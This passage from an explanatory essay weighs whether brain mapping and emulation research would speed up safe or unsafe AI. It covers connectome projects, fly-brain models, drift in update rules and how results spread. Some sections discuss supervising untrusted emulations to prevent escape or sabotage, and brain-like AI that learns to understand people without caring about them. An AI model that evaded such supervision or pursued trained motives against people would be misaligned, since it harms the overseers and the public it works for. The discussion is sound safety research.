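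Byrnes compares the cortex to a trained machine learning model. Someone who obtained all the model's weights would have what it had learned, but only indirect evidence about the training procedure. He thinks a map of the cortex is similar, because the connections are largely a product of the animal's experience. He considers the learning procedure the dangerous part, since he expects people to start building superhuman AI almost as soon as they understand that procedure.

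Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a tangle of specialised circuits, each with its own job, rather than one large learning algorithm, so the wiring itself would show much of how it works. Researchers have studied the hunger circuits closely because of obesity, but they have neglected many others. In 2026 Byrnes estimated that the subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers choose which ones to study first.

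Byrnes believes this would help with alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. An AI that learned as the cortex does would still need something to do what pain, hunger and affection do in people. If developers discovered the cortex's learning algorithm first, they might want to give their AI a drive towards compassion but not know how. Byrnes thinks human social instincts are the source of human morality, so he wants researchers to understand them before anyone builds such an AI.

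He complains that research is now going in the opposite order. Neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms mostly study how reward signals change the learning subsystem, and few ask how the brain calculates those signals. Developers don't need the answer to build a powerful AI, so they may never look for it. This is his main reason for thinking that a map would speed up safety research more than AI development.

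Byrnes also thinks that having wiring maps early could help emulation. He expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate a person could already build AI on the same principles. An emulation project that still had to scan a brain at that point would fall years behind. If it already had complete human wiring maps, it might almost catch up, and with strict secrecy and luck it could have a few years before others built brain-like AI. He admits that this might fail, for instance if the map lacked some essential data or a person's memories did not translate well to computer chips.

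He does not claim that a map would be enough, even for the steering subsystem. Researchers would still need theories about what each circuit is for, and experiments to test them. He would like maps that also show neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) and their receptors. He would prefer maps of human brains, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

The argument assumes that brain-like AI will matter. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and thought that if he was wrong, the transformation would come too soon for any other line of research to make a difference. The timing of the maps is also uncertain. He wrote that it was not crazy to hope for whole primate maps in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton group that mapped the fly brain replied that even a mouse map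 within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a basic human map in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money was short. The later the maps arrive, the less likely they are to influence how people build advanced AI.

### A proposal to map five brains

In 2025, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne published a detailed plan for such a project, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They asked the US Congress for $150 million over five years, through the National Science Foundation, to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles, for example, form lasting pairs, while naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. A circuit found in all five brains would probably be basic to mammals, and differences between the species might explain why some cooperate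 more than others.

About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would cover running costs. The team would release a pilot scan of about ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse map by the end of the second. In the third year it would label the reward circuits, and in the fourth it would add three species and invite alignment researchers to search the data for steering circuits. The maps would be open to everyone.

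The timetable looks very optimistic. If the team scanned the first mouse in the second year, it would need to cover about 42 cubic millimetres a month, roughly 40 times the speed Eon reports. Marblestone and Payne know the technology well, but they also have an interest in the plan, which depends on methods that E11 Bio is developing. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation that set up E11 Bio.

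Their proposal is unusual in presenting spillover as both a safety measure and an economic benefit. They hope AI laboratories will use the reward circuits as a reference design for better-behaved systems, and they suggest the wiring could also be a template for energy-efficient computer chips. The project would end with a workshop for government agencies, including DARPA and IARPA, to plan medical and brain-inspired computing spin-offs. A project run this way would not try to withhold information about the cortex from people building more capable AI.

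In July 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy recommended a "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping mammalian brains. A participant in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay, who helped create Marblestone and Payne's proposal, said a White House document on funding priorities had cited it. However, the reasons given in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* are medical and commercial. The office hopes to make mapping as routine as the Human Genome Project made DNA sequencing, and to find the circuits involved in depression, addiction and autism.

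The neuroscientists quoted in The Transmitter worried mostly about money, and none mentioned a risk from AI. Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah feared that large projects would displace curiosity-driven research. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, a pioneer of brain mapping, pointed out that the field began in universities and would never have existed if everyone in science had only wanted to get rich.

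Research agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the White House recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report*. Congress would still have to provide the money. The NIH was already funding some of the groundwork through five-year awards to teams at more than 40 institutions to develop mapping methods that could eventually handle a human brain.

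### What a map can reveal about learning

Byrnes's claim about the cortex is mostly right, but a wiring map contains some evidence about how synapses change. Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have received the same incoming spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron. If learning depended only on the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, the two synapses should be about equally strong.

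In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues found pairs like this in a small block of rat hippocampus and measured the spines they sat on, since larger synapses are usually stronger. The two spines in each pair were nearly the same size. From the small differences, the team estimated that a synapse there could have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26). This estimate limits how noisy the update rule can be but does not identify the rule.

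Molecular labels can show more. In 2022 Dimitra Vardalaki and colleagues at MIT used expansion microscopy on adult mouse cortex and found that about 30 per cent of synapses were "silent", meaning they lacked the receptors that normally pass on a signal. Such synapses could store new memories without disturbing old ones, which might help explain why animals suffer less from catastrophic forgetting than artificial neural networks do. The finding came from a single laboratory without a whole-brain map, so it also supports Byrnes's view that small studies usually find such things first.

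A map could also test theories that predict a repeated wiring pattern. João Sacramento and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the cortex might achieve something like backpropagation. In their model, certain inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that a pyramidal neuron receives from higher areas, and whatever they fail to cancel serves as an error signal. The model requires these inhibitory neurons to receive a matching input from the same higher areas, and a map with labelled cell types could show whether they do.

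A whole-brain map would have an advantage here over MICrONS, whose cubic-millimetre sample cuts off most long feedback fibres. But smaller experiments that trace selected connections could test the same prediction, so the map might save time without revealing anything that couldn't be learned otherwise.

Scans of many mice would weaken Byrnes's argument more than any single map. If scanning became cheap, a laboratory could train some mice on a task, leave others untrained, scan both groups at different times and compare their synapses. It could not follow the same synapse from one day to the next, but with enough animals it could estimate how particular types of synapse change with learning. If the scans also labelled molecules, they might reveal more about the brain's update rules than one complete map of a mouse. LICONN is well suited to such comparisons, and Tavakoli and colleagues want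 ordinary laboratories to adopt it.

### How much risk is worth taking

Benson-Tilsen, who worries about published maps, gives Byrnes's view only a little credence and doubts the promised benefit. He argues that studying innate drives may be safe partly because it avoids the hardest questions about intelligence, including whether a mind's values stay the same as it changes itself. He thinks alignment research has to answer those questions, so work that avoids them probably won't succeed.

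He also objects that research funders have often accepted a small increase in AI capabilities in return for a larger gain in safety, and he thinks the results have been bad. Because funders have been poor at telling good trade-offs from bad ones, he would start with a strong presumption against any such project, even one with a good argument behind it.

Byrnes agrees that even his ideal mapping project carries some risk, and says he is sad about that. But he thinks the risk is low enough to accept because the project would probably teach people something important about alignment. In his view, researchers should require a large benefit to justify any acceleration of AI, but should not rule it out entirely. Benson-Tilsen gave a rough numerical example, apologising in case it was unfair, in which an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years would not justify shortening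 a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years.

They disagree mostly about the benefit, and there is little evidence to settle the question. Nobody has yet used a map of the hypothalamus to design a reward system that makes an AI behave better. The benefit for alignment will remain a reasonable but untested hope until someone does this on a small scale, perhaps with a well-studied circuit in a mouse.

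A team could reduce the risk by scanning the steering subsystem first. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up a small part of a mouse brain, so mapping them would be faster and cheaper than mapping the whole. Marblestone and Payne would instead map an entire mouse brain before turning to its reward circuits. That order has a scientific advantage because a whole-brain map shows where the inputs to each drive come from. A team could keep much of that advantage by scanning everything and publishing only the steering subsystem and the fibres that lead to it, but it would have to give up the promise of open data. Withholding the rest also would not stop others from using the same kind of scanner on the cortex.

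### Probes for living brains

Eth would rather speed up the development of nanoscale probes for living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom thought scans of dead brains, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could provide enough information for an emulation. Eth doubts this, partly because the brain uses roughly 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signalling chemicals, and partly because cells in a dish may behave differently from cells in a brain. Neuromorphic developers need less of this detail, since those who know the general principles can fill the gaps with invented algorithms.

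Eth accepts that probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI, but argues that they could still make it less likely to arrive first. Suppose that, without probes, AI designed from scratch would arrive in 2040, neuromorphic AI in 2060 and emulation in 2063. If probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation would arrive in 2055 and neuromorphic AI in 2056, but AI designed from scratch would still arrive before both.

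The example depends on probes helping emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI, which is doubtful if the probes also record how synapses change during learning. Neuromorphic AI developers could use the learning rules as soon as they understood them, while an emulation project would still need a complete scan and a working model of everything else in the brain.

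## Training the unmeasured parts, and the loss of human motives

Even a perfect brain scan would not show the rules by which synapses change. An emulation project could try to measure those rules or use machine learning to find substitutes that work. Machine learning is much cheaper, but it may produce a capable system that is not a faithful copy of anyone.

### Why update rules are hard to measure

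Methods that show a synapse in molecular detail destroy the tissue, so a laboratory can image each synapse only once this way. An update rule, however, describes how the same synapse changes from one day to the next. Microscopes that work on living animals can follow a single dendritic spine for days, but they reach only about a millimetre into the brain and show little of the spine's chemistry.

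*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes how a project could get round this by growing neurons in dishes. Technicians turn stem cells into neurons of a chosen type and wait one to three months for them to mature. They stimulate a neuron in a particular way, wait for a set time, fix it with chemicals and read its molecular state under a microscope. Each measurement costs roughly $30 to $100 and captures a single moment, because fixing kills the cell. The table gives the essay's estimates for a programme lasting about a year.

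| Measurements | Microscopes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

By comparison, the essay estimates that scanning a whole human brain would cost about $4 billion with faster microscopes.

Nobody knows how many measurements a project would need. If it tested 1,000 cell types in 10 starting states, with 10 patterns of input and 10 waiting times, it would need a million. If the rules also depended on a stress hormone and a common genetic variation, testing 10 settings of each would raise the total to a hundred million. Neurons in a dish may also change differently from neurons in a brain, where sleep and hormones affect learning.

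Another option is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. With current methods, each simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. A simulation records every step and not just the end, so a project might need 10 to 100 times fewer measurements than it would with dishes, but dishes would still be cheaper.

Training avoids most of this work. A modeller writes the unknown rules with adjustable numbers in them, runs the model, scores the result and changes the numbers to improve the score. The resulting model depends on which results score well.

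### Two models of the fly brain

Two 2024 models of the fruit fly show how much a wiring map can predict with and without training. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used no training. They gave all 127,400 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with constants from earlier research. The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. A separate program predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits others.

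The model's only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which Shiu and colleagues set at 0.275 millivolts. Because the model's neurons leak charge while an input builds up, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

With the real map, simulated sugar signals always reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the signals reached it in only 1 of 100 runs. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to low salt would suppress feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed this prediction.

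Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent were correct. This figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the predictions came from a single screen. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model was correct for 101 of them, but only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting no movement would have been correct for 92. The model got 84 per cent of the remaining predictions right, which is still impressive for a model with one free parameter.

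The model's mistakes came mostly from what the map leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so it misses cases where a neuron works by switching off another that is normally active. It was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides, because the model doesn't include them.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) covered less of the brain but relied heavily on training. It modelled the pathways that detect motion in one eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The map did not show how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a synapse between two given types. The team treated all neurons of a type as identical, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers.

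To find those numbers, the team used backpropagation to train the model to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in film clips. The training used no recordings from real neurons. A small extra network converted the model's activity into the estimates. This network received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly model had to detect the motion.

The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew whether 32 types of neuron respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction across the versions was correct for all 32. The versions also identified the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion. With the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still did well on light and dark but poorly on direction, so training had recovered information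 about the fly that the map alone did not show.

However, a version could do the task well and still have the biology wrong. In real flies, a neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. The trained versions fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion or no direction. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The average error of the group with T4c backwards was only 0.4 per cent higher than that of the group that had it right.

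Across the 50 versions, those with lower error tended to have more realistic motion detectors (the correlation was 0.60), so the error was some guide to the biology. But without recordings of T4c, nobody could have been confident about which group was right. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that copy no particular brain and also learned the same task with different internal mechanisms, depending on their random starting values.

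Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when training recovers the original mechanism. They built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then trained copies that were given the same connections but not their strengths. The activity of matching units in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 when each unit had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but only 0.38 at 80 per cent. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. A project that measures more therefore leaves training less room to produce a different mechanism.

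### Predicting function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues want to fill the gaps while staying closer to biology. Researchers would map the wiring, label important molecules and record the neurons' activity, all in the same worm or young zebrafish. They would also stimulate chosen neurons with light, because many different models can fit recordings of an undisturbed brain. A program would then learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. Once it worked well on small animals, researchers would apply it to maps of mammalian brains.

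Training the unmeasured parts of an emulation is still machine learning, but the model is scored on how closely it resembles real neurons rather than on success at a task. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In 2021, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. A project could therefore estimate many synaptic strengths from a scan.

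But a synapse's current strength does not show how it will change. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the field mostly cannot yet track how neurons and their connections change shape. Their plan is a promising way to recover forward dynamics, but it leaves the update rules largely unsolved. Dropping the biological assumptions and fitting a general-purpose network to recordings would not help much either. One analysis found that even for the worm's 302 neurons, such a network would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

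### From a partial copy to capable AI

Benson-Tilsen argues that filling gaps by training would give AI developers a ready-made way to turn a partial copy of a brain into a capable AI. Suppose a project has copied much of a person's cortex but doesn't know how the synapses change. It adds a flexible learning rule and adjusts it until the system performs well. The result is more capable than the partial copy, but the added ability came from training, not from the person. The project can repeat this whenever it copies more of the brain, and so can anyone who obtains the copy.

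Each step also weakens the reason for trusting the system. People hope an emulation would have human values because it would work the way a particular human brain works. That reason doesn't apply to parts supplied by training. Benson-Tilsen thinks useful parts are much easier to find than the parts a human brain actually uses, because it is easier to score a system on whether it gets things done than on whether it does them in a human way.

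The two groups of T4c neurons are a small example of this, since both let the model detect motion but only one matched the fly. The argument applies less to a project that trains only on recordings, as Zanichelli and colleagues propose, because matching the recordings is a measure of likeness to the brain. Careful training of this kind could fill many gaps without drifting towards whatever is useful.

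This defence is weakest for update rules. Nobody has recordings that show how the synapses of a human brain change over a week, so a project would have little data to match a rule against. The easiest way to test a guessed rule would be to see whether the emulation learns anything with it. But a project that kept whichever rule made the emulation learn best would be searching for good learning algorithms, as AI researchers do, and would have no reason to end up with the human one.

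Choosing a training task is also harder for an emulation of a human brain than for one of a fly's. Biologists know what the fly's motion pathway does, so Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model of it on the right task. Nobody can specify the task that the human frontal cortex performs. A project might instead train on tasks it can score, such as exam questions or programming problems, and this would reward usefulness.

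Benson-Tilsen's argument also assumes that the copied parts contribute something a developer could not easily get elsewhere, but the evidence for this is poor. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used the fly vision model to test whether real wiring helps a network learn faster than random wiring. It seemed to help a great deal when both networks started from values already tuned to the real wiring, but when they started from the same untuned values, the randomly wired network learned just as fast.

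Dhiman then compared the real map with scrambled ones in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. After five training steps, the average error was 0.5155 with the real wiring and 0.5172 with the scrambled wiring, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The test lasted only 5 to 10 steps, and the scrambling moved at most a third of the connections. Longer training might reveal an advantage, but so far this copied circuit has not given machine learning one, and developers already had networks that detect motion.

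Researchers could therefore plausibly turn a partial copy of a brain into AI by training the missing parts, but this is only worth doing if the copied part is valuable. A fly's motion detector probably isn't. A good account of how human synapses learn might be, but a project that had one would no longer need training to fill that gap.

### A copy that lasts 30 seconds

Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. An early emulation could well do something similar. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced accuracy tests, measures how well a model predicts the next 30 seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity from the previous 10 seconds. An emulation built to the designs that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs would also form no lasting memories.

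Suppose a project had a frozen emulation of a good engineer. Users would start it from a saved state, ask a question, take the answer and reset it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running a human emulation at natural speed would cost about $40,000 an hour. Half a minute would therefore cost about $330, and in that time a person can read about 120 words or speak about 75. A language model can write 75 words for less than a cent.

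The emulation would know things the engineer had never written down, and users could ask it what the engineer would think of a plan. But it couldn't work through a problem that would take a person an afternoon, which current AI systems often can do.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested joining many short-lived emulations into a larger reasoning system. Each could leave notes for the next, but an emulation that spent its whole life reading could read only 120 words. Benson-Tilsen doubted that such a system would improve on a modern AI that can run for much longer. He seems right, unless the users need one person's private knowledge or judgement.

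A frozen emulation might stay coherent for longer than 30 seconds. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. But his case is only a rough guide, because many of his synapses could still change. For example, he learned to trace a shape while looking at his hand in a mirror, although he couldn't remember practising.

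Byrnes would count such a copy as dangerous only if it could work out something new, so on its own it would probably add little to the risk from AI.

### Why learning could cause drift

An emulation that could learn would be much more useful, but errors in its update rules would build up. Suppose a rule strengthened certain synapses by 0.1 per cent too much every hour. In a 30-second test, the error would be less than 0.001 per cent, too small to notice. After 30 days, or 720 hours, those synapses would be about twice as strong as they should be (1.001^720 ≈ 2.05).

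Random errors would matter much less. If the hourly error were equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical error after 30 days would be about 2.7 per cent (0.1 × √720). Brains also have processes that bring overactive neurons back towards their usual level, and an emulation that copied these well would drift less, so the danger comes from consistent errors that these processes don't correct.

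The effects of drugs suggest that small errors could matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that some antidepressants alter how people process emotions and some sedatives impair memory, while people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The essay concludes that slightly wrong update rules would probably leave an emulation coherent and recognisable, but with a different personality and way of learning, like someone who had taken a drug for a long time. It also suggests that the emulation could end up in a state that no living brain can reach.

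An emulation might pass short tests perfectly and still have such problems. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) explains that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike when isolated but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. An emulation could therefore match a person in a calm conversation but react quite differently after a week of stress.

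Checking an emulation over a long period would also be hard. Scanning destroys the original brain, so a project could never compare how the emulation changes over the next year with how the person would have changed. Comparing groups of emulated and living mice would expose large errors in learning, but it couldn't show whether a person's sense of fairness had survived.

People change over the years too, so drift alone does not make an emulation dangerous. Drift becomes more worrying if the project corrects it by retraining the emulation for performance. The emulation would then keep improving at its work, while nothing in the training would bring its motives back towards those of the original person.

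### Productive emulations that nobody can trust

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, expected commercial and military pressure to make this problem worse. He thought the first productive emulations might be unstable or inhuman, resembling "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that their makers had gradually altered to improve performance. A company or state that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that did not, and a longer wait would make it more likely that somebody deployed untrustworthy ones.

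Shulman's answer was to shorten the wait by putting untrusted emulations to work on making better ones. Humans would supervise them closely to prevent escape or sabotage, which would slow the work down. Suppose the emulations think 100 times as fast as people, and a share h of the work still has to proceed at human speed. The overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/100).

If humans must do 1 per cent of the work, the project runs about 50 times as fast as a human team. At 5 per cent it runs about 17 times as fast, and at 20 per cent less than 5 times as fast. Shulman argued that the gain could be large even with supervision. The formula supports this if people can check the work much faster than they could do it themselves. Changes to a mind may not be that quick to check, because a harmful change could take months to show.

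The competitive pressure depends on cheap computing, which Shulman assumed. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks at most five times as fast as a person, the work a senior professional does in an hour would cost 40 to 200 times as much when done by the emulation. Few companies would rush to deploy unstable workers at that price, especially if ordinary AI could do the same job. The pressure would be much stronger if developers could build neuromorphic AI by taking a useful part of the emulation, such as its way of learning, and running it cheaply in a system of their own.

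### Is neuromorphic AI the least safe kind?

Bostrom thought so for two main reasons, which Eth summarises. One is the messiness that also explains the dip in Eth's safety curve. The other is that a neuromorphic system would lack safeguards, such as compassion, that the human brain has and a faithful emulation would share.

The first reason is less convincing than it was when Bostrom gave it in 2014. It contrasts neuromorphic AI with AI whose designers understand how it works, but the most capable systems today are large trained networks that nobody fully understands either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that language models still have an advantage over emulations, because people can see more of what happens inside them and will have put far more effort into testing them. Neuromorphic AI would also be open to inspection, but people would start without that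 experience of testing it.

In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues replied to the second reason, arguing that developers of neuromorphic AI can and should reason about it as they would about a person. In particular, they suggested that such an AI may need drives that promote social interaction to develop its intelligence, and that developers could use the same drives to make it friendly to humans. A child, for instance, learns to speak partly by paying attention to people and wanting to communicate with them. If a neuromorphic AI had to learn in a similar way, developers could not make it very capable without giving it some interest in people.

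This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on a strong claim about what intelligence requires. Language models learned a great deal from the products of human social life without having social drives built in. Some people with very little empathy are also highly intelligent. A confidence trickster needs an interest in people as much as a nurse does, but doesn't need to care about them. Developers may be able to build in kindness, but they probably won't need it to make a system capable.

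Byrnes agrees more with Jilk and colleagues than with Bostrom about what is possible. He argues that if humans can be kind, a sufficiently human-like AI could be too. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) covers his distinction between two approaches. Developers could build "social-instinct" AGI, giving it innate drives like those behind human friendship and guilt, or "controlled" AGI, which they would try to make want what its supervisors want.

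But Byrnes fears that developers will do neither well. A developer who copied only the learning parts of the brain could reward sales, military success or high test scores. Understanding people would help the system succeed, so it could learn to understand them very well without caring what happened to them.

His account explains better than Bostrom's point about messiness how a system could have a brain's abilities without human motives. It also suggests that people should worry most about partial copies of cortex that can learn. Even a faithful copy of this kind would have none of the person's innate drives, whereas a frozen emulation of the whole brain would keep much of the person's character for as long as it stayed accurate.

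Even a project that tried to copy the whole brain could miss the drives, which are among the hardest parts to measure. The hypothalamus relies heavily on hormones and neuropeptides, and current models largely leave out these slow chemical signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of such signals. A project that filled in the rest by training could easily replace the source of a person's kindness with something that merely improved the training score. Detailed maps of the steering subsystem would reduce this danger, though they would not show how its signals vary over hours and days.

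Even an emulation that kept all its human motives might behave badly. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that people often treat those with less power badly, and that a greatly enhanced emulation would have far more power than anyone else. Benson-Tilsen accepts that power could corrupt an emulated person, but he thinks the risk would be worth taking with a true emulation, given the danger from other AI. His argument does not extend to a system whose motives came from training.

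## How results reach AI developers

Most results of emulation research would reach AI developers by ordinary routes. Neuroscientists publish papers, share data and code, change jobs and start companies. Sometimes other people can find their own way of doing something just from hearing that it works.

Equations, wiring maps and programs spread easily because anyone can copy them, but skills are harder to pass on. People learn to seal a pipette onto a neuron, or to cut thousands of thin sections without losing any, mostly by working with someone who already can. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone, and that every group that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

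AI companies are less likely to have the skills to copy a laboratory's methods than the skills to use its results. A company that wanted its own brain scanner would probably have to hire people who had built one, but it would need only the equation to use a learning rule, because AI companies already employ people who are good at turning equations into trained networks.

### Papers

The best-known transfer from neuroscience to AI happened through published papers. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a line only in one place, while others respond to it anywhere within a small area. They suggested that each more tolerant cell combines signals from several precise ones. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an image-recognition network with alternating layers of precise and tolerant units. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a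 similar network to read handwritten digits. Such networks, called convolutional networks, dominated computer vision in the 2010s.

The biology mattered here because it suggested the network's layout. But the idea could be explained in a paragraph, and it took almost thirty years to become useful. LeCun's network also relied on backpropagation, which did not come from the brain.

A more recent case concerns learning. Experiments on mice had suggested that some synapses become harder to change after an animal learns a skill, which would protect the memory. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used this idea to reduce catastrophic forgetting. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, their method minimises

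L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)².

L_B is the error on task B, and w_i* is the value that weight i had after task A. F_i estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. If λF_i is 100, moving the weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total. If λF_i is 1, the same move adds only 0.005, so the network learns task B mainly by changing weights that matter little for task A.

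The aim of protecting important connections came from neuroscience, and the formula for F_i from statistics. The method helped one network learn a series of Atari games, though separate networks trained on one game each did better. The method has not become a standard part of training language models.

### Shared data and code

A paper often leaves out details that someone would need to rerun a model. Shared data and code supply those details, and funders increasingly require scientists to share at least the data. Since January 2023 the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. It expects them to share the data by the time they publish or their grant ends, whichever comes first, unless they have legal, ethical or technical reasons to hold it back. The rule does not require them to release their code, but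 many do.

The male fly map published in September 2026 shows how quickly open data can reach machine learning. The following month, *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) described an artificial network built from the whole map. Training set the strength of each connection, regardless of its number of synapses. One copy learned to add whole numbers with sums of up to 100 and got 93 per cent of unseen sums right. Networks with shuffled connections, in which each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, got 68 per cent.

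Another copy learned to match English descriptions to sequences of touches and movements on the fly's legs. It scored 62 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for shuffled networks and 17 per cent for guessing. In a further test, the real wiring beat all 20 shuffled networks.

This is better evidence for the value of real wiring than Dhiman found in the fly's visual system. However, about 30 per cent of the connections in the real map are matched by a connection in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the shuffled networks. If these two-way connections explain the advantage, a developer could add them to any network without using the map. The tasks are also very easy for existing software, and Cho and colleagues did not test a transformer.

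Published code makes reuse easier still. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) releases its fly model as a separate package that others can train. The package is written in PyTorch, a toolkit that most AI researchers already use. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) turns the fly's visual wiring into a reusable core to which developers can attach different inputs and outputs. The tests range from reading handwritten digits to estimating the age of a person's brain from a scan.

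Some code spreads for reasons unrelated to how the brain works. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* reports that in May 2026 NEST, an open-source program for simulating networks of neurons, became one of 52 programs in an industry test of processor speed. Chip makers now have a commercial reason to make brain simulations run fast.

### People and the companies they start

Researchers who change jobs take their skills and their knowledge of published work with them. Thomas Reardon, who started the project that became the web browser Internet Explorer, later took a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded CTRL-labs. The company made a wristband that picks up electrical signals at the wrist and turns them into computer commands. Meta bought the company in 2019, and according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Reardon then spent several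 years at Meta leading the work on the wristband. The wristband could not work without a good understanding of the biology behind those signals, but it was a new way to control a computer, not a more capable AI.

The label "brain-inspired" can also cover a much looser connection. Harvard IQSS's *Memorious* (2025) describes a start-up founded on a Harvard neuroscientist's research into memory. Its product organises a user's conversations, documents and photos so the user can find them again. The research may have influenced what the product brings up and when, but it does not need a model of a brain to work.

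The most direct attempt to turn brain emulation into commercial AI is inait, the company of Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* dates inait's work to 2018, and TechSpot reports that its brain model builds on 18 million lines of code from Markram's earlier research. The company therefore started with existing code, detailed models of neurons and Markram's two decades of experience building such models.

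In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would develop and sell products with inait. They planned to begin with trading algorithms and risk-management tools for finance, and with factory robots that adapt to changing conditions. According to The Decoder, Markram expects inait's models to use less energy than existing AI and to keep learning after customers receive them. The announcement included no test results, and inait does not seem to have since published a comparison with ordinary AI on a standard benchmark.

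GOTO Copenhagen's *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*, the summary of a conference talk from inait, describes a proprietary learning rule that trains inait's digital brains, as backpropagation trains ordinary networks. Blue Brain's published model lacked such a rule. Outsiders can't tell whether inait found the rule in biology or invented it, or whether the detailed cortex model adds anything beyond the rule. Blue Brain's models are open to researchers, so a rival could get much of the biology free, but it would have to find its own learning rule.

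### Liquid AI and the worm

Liquid AI began with research on the worm *C. elegans*. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded the company in 2023 after working on small networks modelled on the worm's nervous system. In one project, they and a colleague took the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch and trained it to control simulated machines and park a small robot. A later network kept only the worm's general layout, in which signals pass from sensory neurons through two intermediate layers to motor neurons. In 2020 the group reported that a network of this kind with 19 neurons could keep a car in its lane, with a conventional network processing the camera images.

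Each neuron in their "liquid" networks follows the equation

dx/dt = −x/τ + f (A − x),

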